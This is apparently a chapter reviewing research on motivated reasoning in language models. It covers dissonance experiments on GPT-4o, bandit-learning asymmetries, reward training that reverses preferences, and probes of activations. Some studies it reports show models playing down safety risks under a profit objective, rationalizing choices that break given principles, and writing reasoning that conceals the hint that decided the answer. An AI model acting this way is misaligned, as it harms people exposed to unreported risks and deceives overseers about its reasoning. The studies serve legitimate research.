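The experiments described so far all studied people, who certainly want things. It is unclear whether a language model wants anything, so a model that reasons as one-sidedly as people do may be doing so without a desire. But researchers first have to show that the model is doing the same thing as people, which has proved hard.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran a dissonance experiment on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In their first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 on the normal distribution. The researchers told the model that it could choose which kind of essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. Then, in a task presented as unrelated, they asked it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge to rate Putin on four seven-point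 scales. Compared with its ratings after the essays on the normal distribution, GPT-4o rated Putin 2.16 standard deviations higher after praising him and 1.80 lower after criticising him.

The second study had 900 runs. In half of them, the researchers again told the model that it could choose. In the other half, they told it which essay to write. The table gives the average rating of Putin, in standard deviations from the average of all 900 runs.

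| | Told what to write | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Essay for Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Essay on statistics | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Essay against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Both essays had a larger effect with choice. The effect size for the favourable essay was 2.75 with choice and 2.01 without it, and for the critical essay it was 1.83 with choice and 1.37 without it.

Comparing these effects with the far smaller ones psychologists find in people is misleading. An effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, and repeated answers from one model probably vary less than answers from different people. With the same averages and twice the spread, the effect size of 2.75 would have been about 1.4.

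About three quarters of the shift in ratings occurred even when the model was following an order. Writing the favourable essay raised the rating by 0.95 when the model had no choice and by 1.24 when it did. Writing the critical essay lowered the rating by 0.81 without a choice and by 1.09 with one.

### The case against context carry-over

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything already in its input. After an essay praising Putin, more praise is a likely continuation. This is context carry-over, the tendency of a model's later text to agree with text already in its input, whoever wrote it. It is a cold explanation because it doesn't require the model to want to agree with the essay.

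Lehr and colleagues accept that carry-over may explain why the ratings shifted without choice. But they argue that it can't explain why choice made the shift larger, because an essay's influence on later text shouldn't depend on who picked its side. They also describe a shift without choice as unusual in people. It is less unusual than they suggest, since students in the 2024 replication shifted as much when told to write as when free to refuse.

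The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o simply wrote better essays when it could choose. They had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how favourable they were, and controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice. This is reasonable evidence against that explanation, though Claude's ratings may have missed whatever made some essays more influential. A stronger check would be to put the essays written with choice into conversations where the researchers had given an order, and the reverse.

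If the essays were equally good, their content alone can't explain the choice effect. But the model's input also included the instructions, and Bem's self-perception account suggests how they could matter. Suppose half of all writers admire a leader. If they are asked to praise him as a favour, and 90% of the admirers and 45% of the rest agree, someone who writes the essay is 67% likely to be an admirer. If an employer orders the essay instead, and 95% of the admirers and 90% of the rest comply, that likelihood is only 51%.

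GPT-4o could have learned from ordinary writing that people's free choices reveal their opinions. It might then give the rating that someone who chose to praise Putin would give. This would explain the choice effect without assuming discomfort or a wish to be consistent.

Lehr and colleagues interpret the choice effect as a sign of something that functions like a human self, but they leave open how closely the underlying process resembles a person's. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) presented the result as evidence that AI can be as irrational as people. The model failed to set the essay aside when told to, but that doesn't show that it wanted its answers to agree.

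### Essays that the model did not write

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times. Each time, the model wrote the essay in some runs, and the researchers supplied it in the user's message in others. The first repetition used the ordinary chat interface, the second used the interface programmers use, and the third put the whole conversation in one block of text that labelled who had written what. In all three, the ratings followed the side the essay took, whoever had written it.

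This shows that the model's ratings can shift without it writing an essay. Carry-over explains why someone else's essay has this effect, but dissonance and self-perception don't, because both depend on a person's own behaviour. The experiment doesn't rule out that an essay has more influence when the model wrote it. Because Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, they did not test the effect of choice.

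They have two further arguments about choice. One is that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly affect what a model writes, and Lehr and colleagues haven't shown that the choice effect is anything more. This objection is serious because the prompt that offered a choice also explained why one essay would be more useful, and the prompt that gave an order didn't. Researchers could test this by writing many versions of each instruction and checking whether the effect appears in all of them.

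The other argument is that the context window, meaning all the text available to the model, is a fact about how models work and not a rival hypothesis. Any effect in a language model is an effect of that text, whichever explanation of the result is correct, just as every explanation of a human judgment involves the brain. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff similarly argue that critics who dismiss models as "just" predictors of the next word should specify which capacities the models lack.

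Cummins and colleagues do specify one, the ability to tell the model's own text from the user's. But chat systems normally mark who wrote each turn, so the model has this information. The experiment shows that ratings can shift when the model hasn't written the essay, but not that the model can't tell who wrote it.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answered that they had originally claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and had said that this doesn't indicate sentience. They also presented new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence.

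An experiment to settle what causes the choice effect would have to vary both whether the model is offered a choice and whether it wrote the essay. If offering a choice strengthens the effect of a supplied essay as much as that of the model's own, the wording of the offer is probably responsible. If it strengthens only the effect of the model's own essay, the wording is a less likely cause. Bem's explanation would still fit the second result, because it is also about what one's own choices reveal. The experiment could therefore show that the model treats its own choices as special without showing that it wants to be consistent.

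### Writing the theory into the model

Lehr and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, and the evidence from other models is mixed. Kundu and Goswami (2025) tested several models for cognitive dissonance in *AI Through the Human Lens* and reported that the models contradicted themselves. But dissonance theory is about what people do to get rid of a contradiction, so contradictory answers alone are not evidence for it.

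In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 2, an open model from Google, to play characters in three classic experiments. In one of these, by Festinger and Carlsmith, people praise a dull task to someone else. When Gemma 2 played the characters without further guidance, their attitudes didn't change in any of the experiments.

The researchers also created characters that worked through a series of questions before acting. The version based on Festinger's theory listed the character's attitudes and beliefs and looked for conflicts with its behaviour. If it found one that mattered, it recorded that the character felt discomfort and picked a way to resolve it. The version based on Bem's theory asked three questions about what the character's behaviour revealed. Both versions produced the attitude changes found in the original experiments,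 as did one based on a theory about self-image.

A hot procedure and a cold one, running on the same model, led to the same kind of behaviour. Research on people has run into the same problem, but here anyone can read the procedure. The "discomfort" was a line of text that the researchers' instructions had called for. These characters' success is not evidence for any of the theories, because Matyas and colleagues adjusted the simulations by hand until the classic results appeared reliably. They consider these adjustments a useful part of the method, since they reveal conditions that the original theories left out.

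The unguided characters are more informative about carry-over. Their earlier behaviour was in the model's input, yet their attitudes didn't shift to match it, so a model's output doesn't automatically agree with earlier text. Carry-over may need more text than a brief remark to another participant, or it may be weaker when the model is playing someone with a detailed life history.

### Political experiments without a party

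In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four political experiments, including Bolsen and colleagues' experiment on the American energy law. The others covered subjects such as fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts. Some prompts encouraged accuracy, while others stressed party loyalty or how divided the parties were.

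Pate and colleagues call a model "base" when the prompt doesn't assign it a persona, such as a 50-year-old Republican. The term more often means a model that hasn't been further trained to follow instructions, but these models had been.

The researchers ranked the conditions of each experiment by how much support the policy received, and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the models' ranking matched the human one. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs of conditions that people and the model put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Complete agreement gives 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

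No model closely matched people on any experiment. The highest score was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law experiment, meaning that about three quarters of the pairs were in the same order. But the same model scored −0.26 on the experiment about oil drilling and immigration.

Ten models and four experiments should give 40 results, but 18 are missing because the researchers dropped a model from an experiment if it gave no answer more than 10% of the time in any condition. Only three models were kept in all four experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was dropped from every one.

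These gaps follow a pattern. On the energy law, for example, three of the models failed to answer at different rates depending on whether the prompt encouraged accuracy, party loyalty or neither. If a model stops answering when a question becomes partisan, its answers will be missing from the conditions where partisan bias is most likely to show. Dissonance researchers had a similar problem when they dropped the students who refused to write the essay.

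The models had no persona, which makes the result harder to interpret. Asking a Democrat to justify her party loyalty reminds her of something she cares about, but a model without a persona has no party. Where the original studies split their results by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats, because models' answers tend to lean left. But a model can lean left without wanting to agree with Democrats. If the prompts never gave the models a directional goal, the experiments couldn't show how the models reason when they have one.

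The conditions also differed in ways unrelated to motivation, such as the strength of the arguments, so a model could have failed to match people because it judged arguments differently. There is some evidence of this from the two experiments that measured both support for a policy and ratings of the arguments for and against it. People's support closely followed their ratings (tau of 0.79 and 0.90), but the link was weaker in every model (0.38 to 0.77 in one experiment and 0.19 to 0.66 in the other).

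The study by Pate and colleagues is good evidence that researchers shouldn't use these models as substitutes for people in such surveys. It is weaker evidence about whether models can reason toward a conclusion that suits a goal. The study cites work by Saloni Dash and colleagues that reports human-like motivated reasoning in models given personas. In one of their own four experiments, Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic details, but the answers still didn't match people's.

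### A goal supplied by the prompt

A more direct approach is to state a goal in the prompt and keep the evidence the same. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had eight models act as a financial assistant at a fictional cleaning-products company. Each model read a document that paired an ambiguous warning sign with reassurance from one of the company's experts. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that four was still too few to require a report to the board.

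Some prompts included an extra paragraph that made maximising profit the model's main objective and asked it not to escalate routine problems or miss serious ones. The paragraph did not tell the model to play down risks. Across 3,600 runs, including some with a more detailed version of the paragraph, the profit objective made the models more permissive.

| | No stated objective | Profit objective |
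|---|---|---|
| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% |
| Used financial reasons to dismiss the risk | 24.2% | 36.1% |
| Used financial reasons to support escalation | 56.0% | 46.1% |

When the models had an objective, the share of answers that accepted the expert's reassurance rose by 6.8 percentage points, and the models rated the same problems as less severe. They chose "low" 0.3% of the time without an objective and more often with one. In more than 99% of runs, the models acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning.

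This resembles Kunda's description of motivated reasoning, in which people build a respectable case for the conclusion that suits them. The same models read the same documents with and without the objective, so different background knowledge can't explain the difference, as it might in many experiments on people.

But the goal belongs to the invented company. The models were in much the same position as Ginossar and Trope's participants, who answered as the car company's lawyer and didn't need to care about the client for their answers to change. The experiment shows that a goal in the prompt can bias a model's judgment, but not that the model already had a goal of its own.

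It is also unclear whether the models judged the danger differently or only recommended different actions. The mushroom sorter and the walker in the earlier example needed different amounts of evidence because their mistakes had different consequences. Likewise, a model told to care about profit may recommend fewer reports to the board because each one is expensive, without changing its estimate of the danger.

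The severity ratings don't clearly answer this, because the form didn't explain whether "severity" meant harm to workers or harm to the business. The paper acknowledges the ambiguity and relies mainly on the recommendations to the board, whose meaning is clearer. But a change in costs could explain those recommendations more easily than any of the other answers. It would be better to ask for the probability that a worker will be seriously injured in the next year. That question means the same thing whatever the company's objective is, and a lower answer under the profit objective would be hard to explain by costs.

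In a follow-up with four models, So removed the warning about escalating routine problems and tried several objectives. A profit objective alone still raised the rate of permissive judgments by 8.3 points, while a safety objective alone had almost no effect (0.6 points).

For So, the second result is evidence that the models weren't just following instructions, since an instruction to focus on safety should have made them more cautious. But a directional goal should have done that too. The instruction may have failed to make them more cautious because every prompt already contained company policies telling the model to report safety trends that suggested a wider risk. The phrase "sound business judgment" raised permissive judgments by 7.2 points and "reasonable diligence" by 6.1, although the 6.1-point rise was not quite statistically significant. This is another difficulty for So's interpretation,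 because neither phrase clearly favours dismissing a risk. Business language of any kind may lead a model to answer as a manager would be expected to.

In the main experiment, the profit objective raised permissive judgments by about 21 points in OpenAI's o4-mini but had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or a Qwen model from Alibaba. In a small preliminary test, setting o4-mini to reason for longer cut the effect from about 20 points to 3. Kahan's theory predicts the opposite for people, whose reasoning ability is supposed to help them defend the conclusion they favour. The preliminary test had only ten runs for each combination of settings, so its result needs repeating.

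### Models that know the experiment

A language model's training text is likely to include descriptions of famous experiments and their results, so the model may produce the expected behaviour because it matches the experiment to those descriptions. Most students in a dissonance experiment, by contrast, have probably never heard of the experiment it is based on.

In the preprint *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line. The answer was obvious, but several actors first gave the same wrong answer aloud, and about a third of participants went along with them. In Bose's version, scripted participants all wrote the same wrong answer before the model replied.

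OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B conformed in none of 120 trials when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment. In some of the trials that named the experiment, the model gave the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group. Two of Meta's Llama models conformed at rates close to zero with both prompts.

The unlabelled result rules out a general tendency to follow the majority on easy questions, at least in these three models. It also shows that context carry-over has limits, because the models gave the right answer even when their input repeated the same wrong one several times. Carry-over may be stronger when a question has no clear answer, such as how good a leader someone is.

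The labelled result is harder to explain. The model may have recognised the experiment and acted as a participant is supposed to, or it may have treated the word "conformity" as an instruction to conform. Bose raises both possibilities and suggests mislabelling the task to tell them apart. The model was probably not repeating a remembered statistic, because its 83% conformity rate is far above the human figure. It also conformed 39% of the time when Bose kept the label but replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols.

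The same model gave different results for other biases. Naming the experiment produced a framing effect, in which people prefer a safe option when outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when they are described as losses. But nothing produced the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with a failing project because they have already spent money on it. If the model reproduced every famous result in its training data, it should have shown this effect too.

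This matters for the dispute over GPT-4o because Lehr and colleagues gave the model instructions typical of dissonance experiments on people. GPT-4o may have recognised them without being told what they were, even though the textbook version of Asch's task had no effect on gpt-oss-120B until Bose named the task.

Another reason to suspect that GPT-4o learned the choice effect from the literature is that decades of published studies report the effect, but the 2024 replication did not find it. If the replication is right, GPT-4o behaves more like the people described in textbooks than like people in general. Eddie Harmon-Jones, who worked on the GPT-4o study, is among the critics who think the replication failed to remove students' sense of choice. If they are right, the model may resemble real people after all.

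### Testing how models search for evidence

The same problem affects experiments on one-sided hypothesis testing. Wason's 2-4-6 task is so famous that a model may only be repeating the known answer when it solves the task, or the known mistake when it fails in the usual way.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models reasoning tasks from psychology and found that the models' errors often differed from people's. The models' answers were also inconsistent. A single wrong answer from such a model is therefore poor evidence of a stable bias, and researchers need to repeat each task many times.

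A better version of Wason's task would keep its structure and change its content, as Bose did with Asch's lines. For example, an experimenter could show a model the invented words "ba, bano, banomi" and tell it they fit a rule. The obvious guess is that each word has two more letters than the last, but the real rule is that each word is longer than the last. The model could propose other sets, and the experimenter could count how many of them, like "ba, ban, banomitu", would expose a wrong guess.

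The experimenter should also include rules that are narrower than the obvious guess. Klayman and Ha showed that, with such rules, trying examples that are expected to get a "yes" is a good way to find the mistake. A model that always tests this way may therefore have a sensible habit that fails only when the rule is broad. A model that stops early only when the first few answers are "yes" would be doing what many of Wason's students did.

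To test the effect of a goal, the experimenter could tell the model in some runs that a client hopes the rule is "add two letters", and in others that the client hopes it is "each word is longer". The prompt should also say that the client will be paid according to the true rule, whatever the model reports, so that a false report would not help the client. If the model stopped testing sooner when its current guess was the one the client hoped for, the goal in the prompt would have affected its search for evidence. This could happen even if the model had no preference of its own about the rule.

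## Experiments that train models or read their internal states

When So put a profit objective in a prompt, he controlled the goal the model read, but not the habits left by its earlier training. Researchers who train a model themselves know what they rewarded. They can also take a second copy of the same model, reward the opposite, and see whether its reasoning is biased in the opposite direction, which is impossible with a person.

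The method is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs or actions more likely. Psychologists use the same name for how people and animals learn by trial and error, and the two fields share some equations.

### Learning from wins and losses

In a typical experiment on people, a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing how often each one pays. Psychologists assume that each result changes the player's expectation by a fraction of the surprise:

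new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation)

The fraction α is the learning rate. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the player expects 0.5. If α is 0.3, a win raises the expectation to 0.65 and a loss lowers it to 0.35. To allow for bias, researchers use two rates, α⁺ for outcomes better than expected and α⁻ for outcomes worse than expected. If α⁺ is 0.3 and α⁻ is 0.1, a win still raises the expectation to 0.65, but a loss lowers it only to 0.45.

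A player like this stays too optimistic, however long they play. If a machine pays with probability p, the average expectation V settles where the upward and downward changes balance:

p × α⁺ × (1 − V) = (1 − p) × α⁻ × V

For a machine that pays half the time, these rates give V = 0.75.

Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, found that people learn at a higher rate from outcomes that are better than expected than from outcomes that are worse. The life-events task gave a similar result, but it involved illnesses and crimes rather than small winnings. The researchers concluded that optimistic updating may come from a basic learning process that isn't specific to abstract beliefs about the future.

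In 2020, Valérian Chambon and colleagues found two limits to the pattern. When people also saw what the other machine would have paid, the asymmetry reversed for that machine, and they learned more from finding out that it would have lost. The asymmetry disappeared when they saw the results of choices they hadn't made themselves. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices*, a summary from the researchers' institute, ENS in Paris, suggests that people interpret events differently depending on how much control they think they have.

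A wish to have chosen well would explain all of this, since a win on one's own machine and a loss on the other are both flattering. A bias toward existing beliefs could produce the same pattern, because people usually choose the machine they think is better. The welcome results are therefore also the expected ones, as they were with the coloured balls used to inform students about their rank.

The asymmetry appears in many other studies. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, a 2022 review by Palminteri and Lebreton, reports it across different settings and species. Vandendriessche and Palminteri (2023), in *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life*, describe a study where university students were more likely to revise their grade expectations after a better-than-expected result than after a worse-than-expected one. But *Adaptive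 Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* reports the opposite asymmetry in a task where people predicted rewards. Their learning rates were higher for worse-than-expected outcomes.

### Claude v1.3 and networks trained only for reward

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) gave these games to Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. Each prompt described the casinos, listed the earlier plays and their results, and asked which machine to choose next. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stayed fixed during the game, so it could learn about the machines only from the prompt.

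The first game copied Lefebvre and colleagues' design, with two machines in each of four casinos and 24 visits to each casino. Over 50 runs, Claude's choices fitted a learning rate of 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse ones. At those rates, one win would raise an estimated 50% chance of winning to 94%, and one loss would lower it to 45%. People showed the same bias, but less strongly.

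The two limits that Chambon and colleagues had found also appeared in the model. When the prompt included what the unchosen machine would have paid, the asymmetry for that machine reversed. When the prompt said that someone else had played, one learning rate was enough to describe how the model learned from both wins and losses. In that game, the rates for the model's own plays were 0.35 and 0.08, so the size of the asymmetry depends heavily on the game.

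Claude was trained on human writing and might have picked up human optimism from it. Schubert and colleagues therefore also trained small networks without any human writing. These networks had the same basic design as a language model, but their only input was a record of choices and results, with a few signals about the state of the game. Each training game used new machines with randomly chosen payout rates, and training adjusted the networks to earn as much as possible. The researchers then fixed the weights and tested the networks on all three games. The networks earned more than either Claude or people, and their choices showed the same asymmetry, which reversed and disappeared under the same conditions.

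The training rewarded only winnings, so the asymmetry may be part of playing well. Suppose a player has worked out that one machine pays 75% of the time and the other 25%. If the player's learning rate is 0.5 for both wins and losses, two losses in a row lower the player's estimate for the good machine from 75% to 19%, and the player leaves it. Two plays on the good machine will both lose one time in 16. A rate of 0.1 avoids this mistake, but the player then takes a long time to find the good machine. A player who learns quickly from wins and slowly from losses can settle on the good machine early and stay there through some bad luck.

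If this is right, the asymmetry doesn't require a wish to have chosen well. Training rewarded the networks for winning but, as with the walker and the mushroom, a conclusion about a machine helped them only if it led to better choices. People may have the same asymmetry for the same reason, though they may also enjoy being right.

### When an even-handed player looks biased

In all these games, researchers inferred players' expectations from their choices, but players who learn in quite different ways can make similar choices. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Katahira showing that a tendency to repeat past choices can create a false asymmetry. Any sensible player tends to stay with a machine after a win. A player who stays out of habit also stays after a loss, so the fitted rule makes it look as if the player learned very little from the loss.

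Habit could produce the other two results as well. A habitual player also stays with the same machine after learning that the other one would have won, which looks like ignoring good news about the unchosen machine. And a habit of repeating one's own choices should not create an asymmetry when another person makes the choices.

This objection is especially serious for a language model, because context carry-over favours whichever machine appears repeatedly in the prompt. Schubert and colleagues compared several versions of the learning rule, but none accounted for repetition. They accept that another process might produce the pattern.

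Godara found another way for an unbiased player to look biased. A Bayesian who starts with no idea how often a machine pays should estimate its payout rate as:

(wins + 1) / (plays + 2)

This amounts to using the learning rule with the same rate for wins and losses, but lowering that rate with experience, from 1/3 for the first play to 1/4 for the second and 1/23 for the twenty-first. After 15 wins in 20 plays, the estimate is 73%. One more loss lowers it only to 70%, so the player has little reason to switch machines. Researchers who assume that learning rates stay constant can mistake this late reluctance to switch for a low learning rate for losses. Godara simulated Bayesian players in games that also revealed the unchosen machine's result, fitted the usual model to their choices, and found the same biases that researchers report in people.

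Godara then refitted data from a 2017 experiment on people. After a penalty for extra parameters, the Bayesian model was the best fit for more participants than any other model. The model with separate rates for every kind of outcome fitted best without the penalty, as the most flexible model usually does. Godara suggests that a mixture of bias and falling rates may describe people better, and doesn't conclude that they are Bayesian.

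The small networks may have learned in a similar way. Schubert and colleagues note that this kind of training produces approximately Bayesian players, so the networks may have looked biased without treating wins and losses differently. The networks' results would then be weaker evidence that asymmetric updating is useful, but would still show that the pattern can appear in a player with no wish to have chosen well.

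Godara proposes a test to distinguish biased players from Bayesian ones. A biased player will overestimate a machine that pays half the time, perhaps at 75%, while a Bayesian's estimate will be close to 50%. If the experimenter then offers a new machine that pays 60% of the time, the Bayesian should switch to it and the biased player should not. The experimenter would have to be careful about how players learn about the new machine, because a biased player who tries it will overestimate it too. With a language model, the experimenter can also ask directly how often each machine will pay.

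### What newer models do

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave a similar game to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model. In one version, both options gave a reward 25% of the time, and people in an earlier study had divided their choices about evenly. The models nearly always started with the first option. At the least random setting, they chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. GPT-4.1 switched after 9% of losses, and the other two models after 3%.

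These models would probably seem to learn little from losses, but Wang and colleagues fitted only one learning rate, so their study doesn't test for an asymmetry. The study does show how strong the tendency to repeat a choice can be. When two options are equally poor, staying with one doesn't lower the average reward, but a player who doesn't know they are equal should try both.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports almost the opposite problem in its models, which reacted strongly to recent results and tended to pick whichever option had just done better. People sometimes became more likely to switch after any rare result, even one that favoured the option they already had. Since one group of models hardly responded to a loss and the other responded strongly to the latest result, Claude v1.3's rates don't describe language models in general.

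Optimism also differs between models. *OptimismBench* (2026) measured whether 16 models favour good outcomes over bad ones when they judge probabilities. Fourteen leaned toward good outcomes, while the two from Anthropic leaned toward bad ones. The direction seemed to depend on how each company trains a model after it has learned to predict text. This later training reduced the bias in all five comparisons of Qwen models and increased optimism in all four comparisons of Llama models.

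These are probability estimates, not learning rates, so a model can start with an optimistic estimate and still update correctly, as a Bayesian with an optimistic prior would. But the result shows that a company's training can change which way a model's estimates lean, perhaps without anyone intending it.

### Rewarding opposite answers

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, deliberately reversed the reward and studied the arguments the model then wrote. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and two sets of about 300 questions. One set asked the model to choose between a safe option with a middling result and a risky one that might turn out better or worse. The other asked it to choose between a reward now and a larger one later.

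For each training question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with some reasoning followed by a recommendation. A program gave an answer 1 point if it recommended the option the researchers had decided to reward, and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for bad formatting. Training then made the model more likely to write text like its highest-scoring answer and less likely to write text like its lowest-scoring one. The researchers did this for ten rounds. They trained separate copies of the model to recommend safe options, risky options, immediate rewards and delayed rewards.

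They then gave each copy about 60 new questions, with a list of principles that favoured the opposite of what it had been rewarded for. As training went on, all four copies increasingly ignored the principles and recommended the rewarded option. The copies also wrote reasons why this was acceptable. In one case, the model should have chosen the greatest long-term benefit under the principles, but it chose the immediate reward and wrote of the alternative, "I may not even need it in a year".

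The reversal is the most valuable part of the experiment. The copies began as the same model and ended up arguing for opposite conclusions, so the difference has to come from the reward. If only the copy rewarded for caution had argued its way back to caution, the cause might have been something Llama had learned earlier, such as a belief that gambling is unwise. The experiment is close to the design Kunda recommended, in which the experimenter decides which conclusion a person wants.

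To measure the change in reasoning, Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score each answer from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated). They gave it the principles, the question and the reasoning, along with a description of warning signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. The scores rose during training as the models followed the principles less often.

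One of the researchers also scored 50 answers that the copy trained to prefer immediate rewards gave in a late round. The two scores were identical in 27 cases, within one point in 46, and at opposite ends of the scale in one. When scores of 1 and 2 were grouped together and the rest formed a second group, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

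The agreement is good, but it comes from a single human rater who knew what the experiment was about, and it covers only one of the four copies. It also shows only that a person and a model recognise the same pattern. Howe and Carroll, like Kunda, define motivated reasoning by a desired outcome, but both raters could see only strained arguments, not a desire. One would also expect such arguments from a model that has to reconcile an answer with principles that forbid it.

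### Answering first and reasoning afterwards

The main weakness of the experiment is that, in the choice tasks, the model was prompted to say what it thought the correct response was before going through the principles one by one. Once the model has written "the safe option", later text is likely to agree with it because that answer remains in the context. The reward may have changed only the first answer, and the model's ordinary tendency to stay consistent may have produced the arguments.

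Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes everything in one go and has already read the principles when it gives its first answer. The model therefore had the information it needed to follow the principles, but its first answer could still have influenced the reasoning that came after it.

Howe and Carroll also ran a version in which the models had to follow the principles without answering first. The models then followed the principles more often on average, but in most tasks they still followed them less and less as training went on. Answering first therefore can't explain all the disobedience. Howe and Carroll say that strained reasoning usually increased in this version too, though less smoothly.

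An experimenter could measure the effect of the first answer by writing it for the model. For example, the experimenter could insert "the risky option" at the start of the reasoning of the copy rewarded for caution. If the copy then defends the risky option, carry-over from the first answer explains most of the bias. If it argues its way back to the safe option, the reward has affected its reasoning as well as its first answer. The experimenter should also run this test on the original, untrained model to see how far it defends whatever answer it is given.

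Even a clear result would leave a cold explanation possible. A model that earns a point whenever it recommends the safe option may learn that safe options are the correct answers to such questions. It would then treat the principles as a poor guide to the right answer and look for a reading of them that fits, as someone with a strong prior belief does. A model can learn a belief from reward as easily as a preference, so reversing the reward doesn't separate the two as cleanly as assigning teammates by lot would with people.

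To separate them, the experimenters would have to ask both copies factual questions, such as how likely a particular gamble is to pay off. They could reward accurate estimates during training so that neither copy has a reason to distort them. If the two copies agreed on the odds but still argued for opposite choices, different beliefs about the gamble could not be the reason. The copies might still disagree about which kind of answer the questioner regards as correct, so the experimenters should ask about that too.

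The results also need repeating. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, so they report no margins of error, and they tried many other training runs and prompts that they don't describe. They tested only one small model and rewarded a single kind of answer throughout each training run. Ordinary training mixes many aims, and they say they don't know whether a small share of bad rewards would have a similar effect.

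### Reading the answer before the reasoning

A model's written reasoning may leave out what decided the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, therefore looked at activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each piece of text. They tested three small open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on multiple-choice questions about algebra, science, common sense and general knowledge.

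The models answered each question with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, a label in the prompt marking one option as correct, or an earlier answer that seemed to come from the model itself. Mirtaheri and Belkin called the reasoning motivated if a model chose A without the hint and switched to B when the hint favoured B. They called the answer resistant if the model stayed with A despite the hint, and aligned if it would have chosen B anyway. They left out cases where the written reasoning mentioned an expert or a label as a hint.

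They then trained probes, separate programs that try to predict something from the activations, and tested them on new questions.

| What the probe had to work out | When it read the activations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which option the hint favoured | After the reasoning | Over 86% correct for Qwen and Gemma, lower for Llama (guessing gives 20–25%) |
| Whether the model would switch to the hinted option | Before the reasoning | 65–82% (guessing gives 50%) |
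| Whether a model that gave the hinted answer had switched to it | Before the reasoning | About as good as GPT-5 nano, which read all the reasoning |
| Whether a model that gave the hinted answer had switched to it | After the reasoning | Better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for Llama |

The percentages in the second row give the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen case of switching higher than a randomly chosen case of anything else, not the share of correct answers. A probe at 65% is only somewhat useful, while one at 82% is fairly good. Either way, before a model has written any reasons for the hinted answer, its activations often indicate that it will adopt it.

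This fits the idea that the model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. However, in the one case that Mirtaheri and Belkin present in detail, where the hint given to Qwen was an expert's opinion, a probe of one of the middle layers did little better than chance midway through the reasoning, though it identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start and 95% near the end. The model may have considered the question on its merits for a while and then returned to the hint. Or it may have used the hint throughout without the probe detecting it, since the hint stayed in its input and the probe read the activations at only one point in the text at a time.

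### Why the probes don't reveal a wish

Finding the hinted option in the activations shows only that the model has retained information from the prompt. The probes could often identify the hint even when the model later gave a different answer, so the information can be present without determining the answer.

Predicting a switch is more impressive, but a model can have good reason to switch. Suppose a model without a hint gives A a 40% chance of being correct, B 30%, and C and D 15% each. An expert who is right 70% of the time, and who picks each wrong option equally often, then says B. The weights for the four options become:

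A: 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.040
B: 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.210
C and D: 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 each

B's share of the total is 0.21/0.28, or 75%, so the model should switch to B. A model that began with 95% on A, 3% on B and 1% on each of the others should still give A about 81% after the same hint, so it should not switch.

A probe that measured only the model's uncertainty could therefore predict many of the switches. Consistent with this, the models switched much more on common-sense questions, where several answers may seem plausible, than on algebra, where they could work out the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin could test this explanation by comparing questions on which the model was equally confident without the hint. If the probe still predicted which answers would change, it would be detecting something other than uncertainty.

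The hints also gave the model different tasks. The most effective one presented an answer as the model's own earlier response and had the model explain its reasoning. A model that defends that answer may only be doing what the user asked. The study still counts this as motivated reasoning, because its definition depends on whether the answer changed, not why.

The model's failure to mention the hint is a better reason for suspicion. Someone who changes an answer because of an expert's opinion, then presents the new answer as the result of independent thought, has given a misleading account. But a missing reason doesn't show that the reasoner wanted the conclusion, because people also leave out their real reasons when they don't know them or when they think the question calls for an argument.

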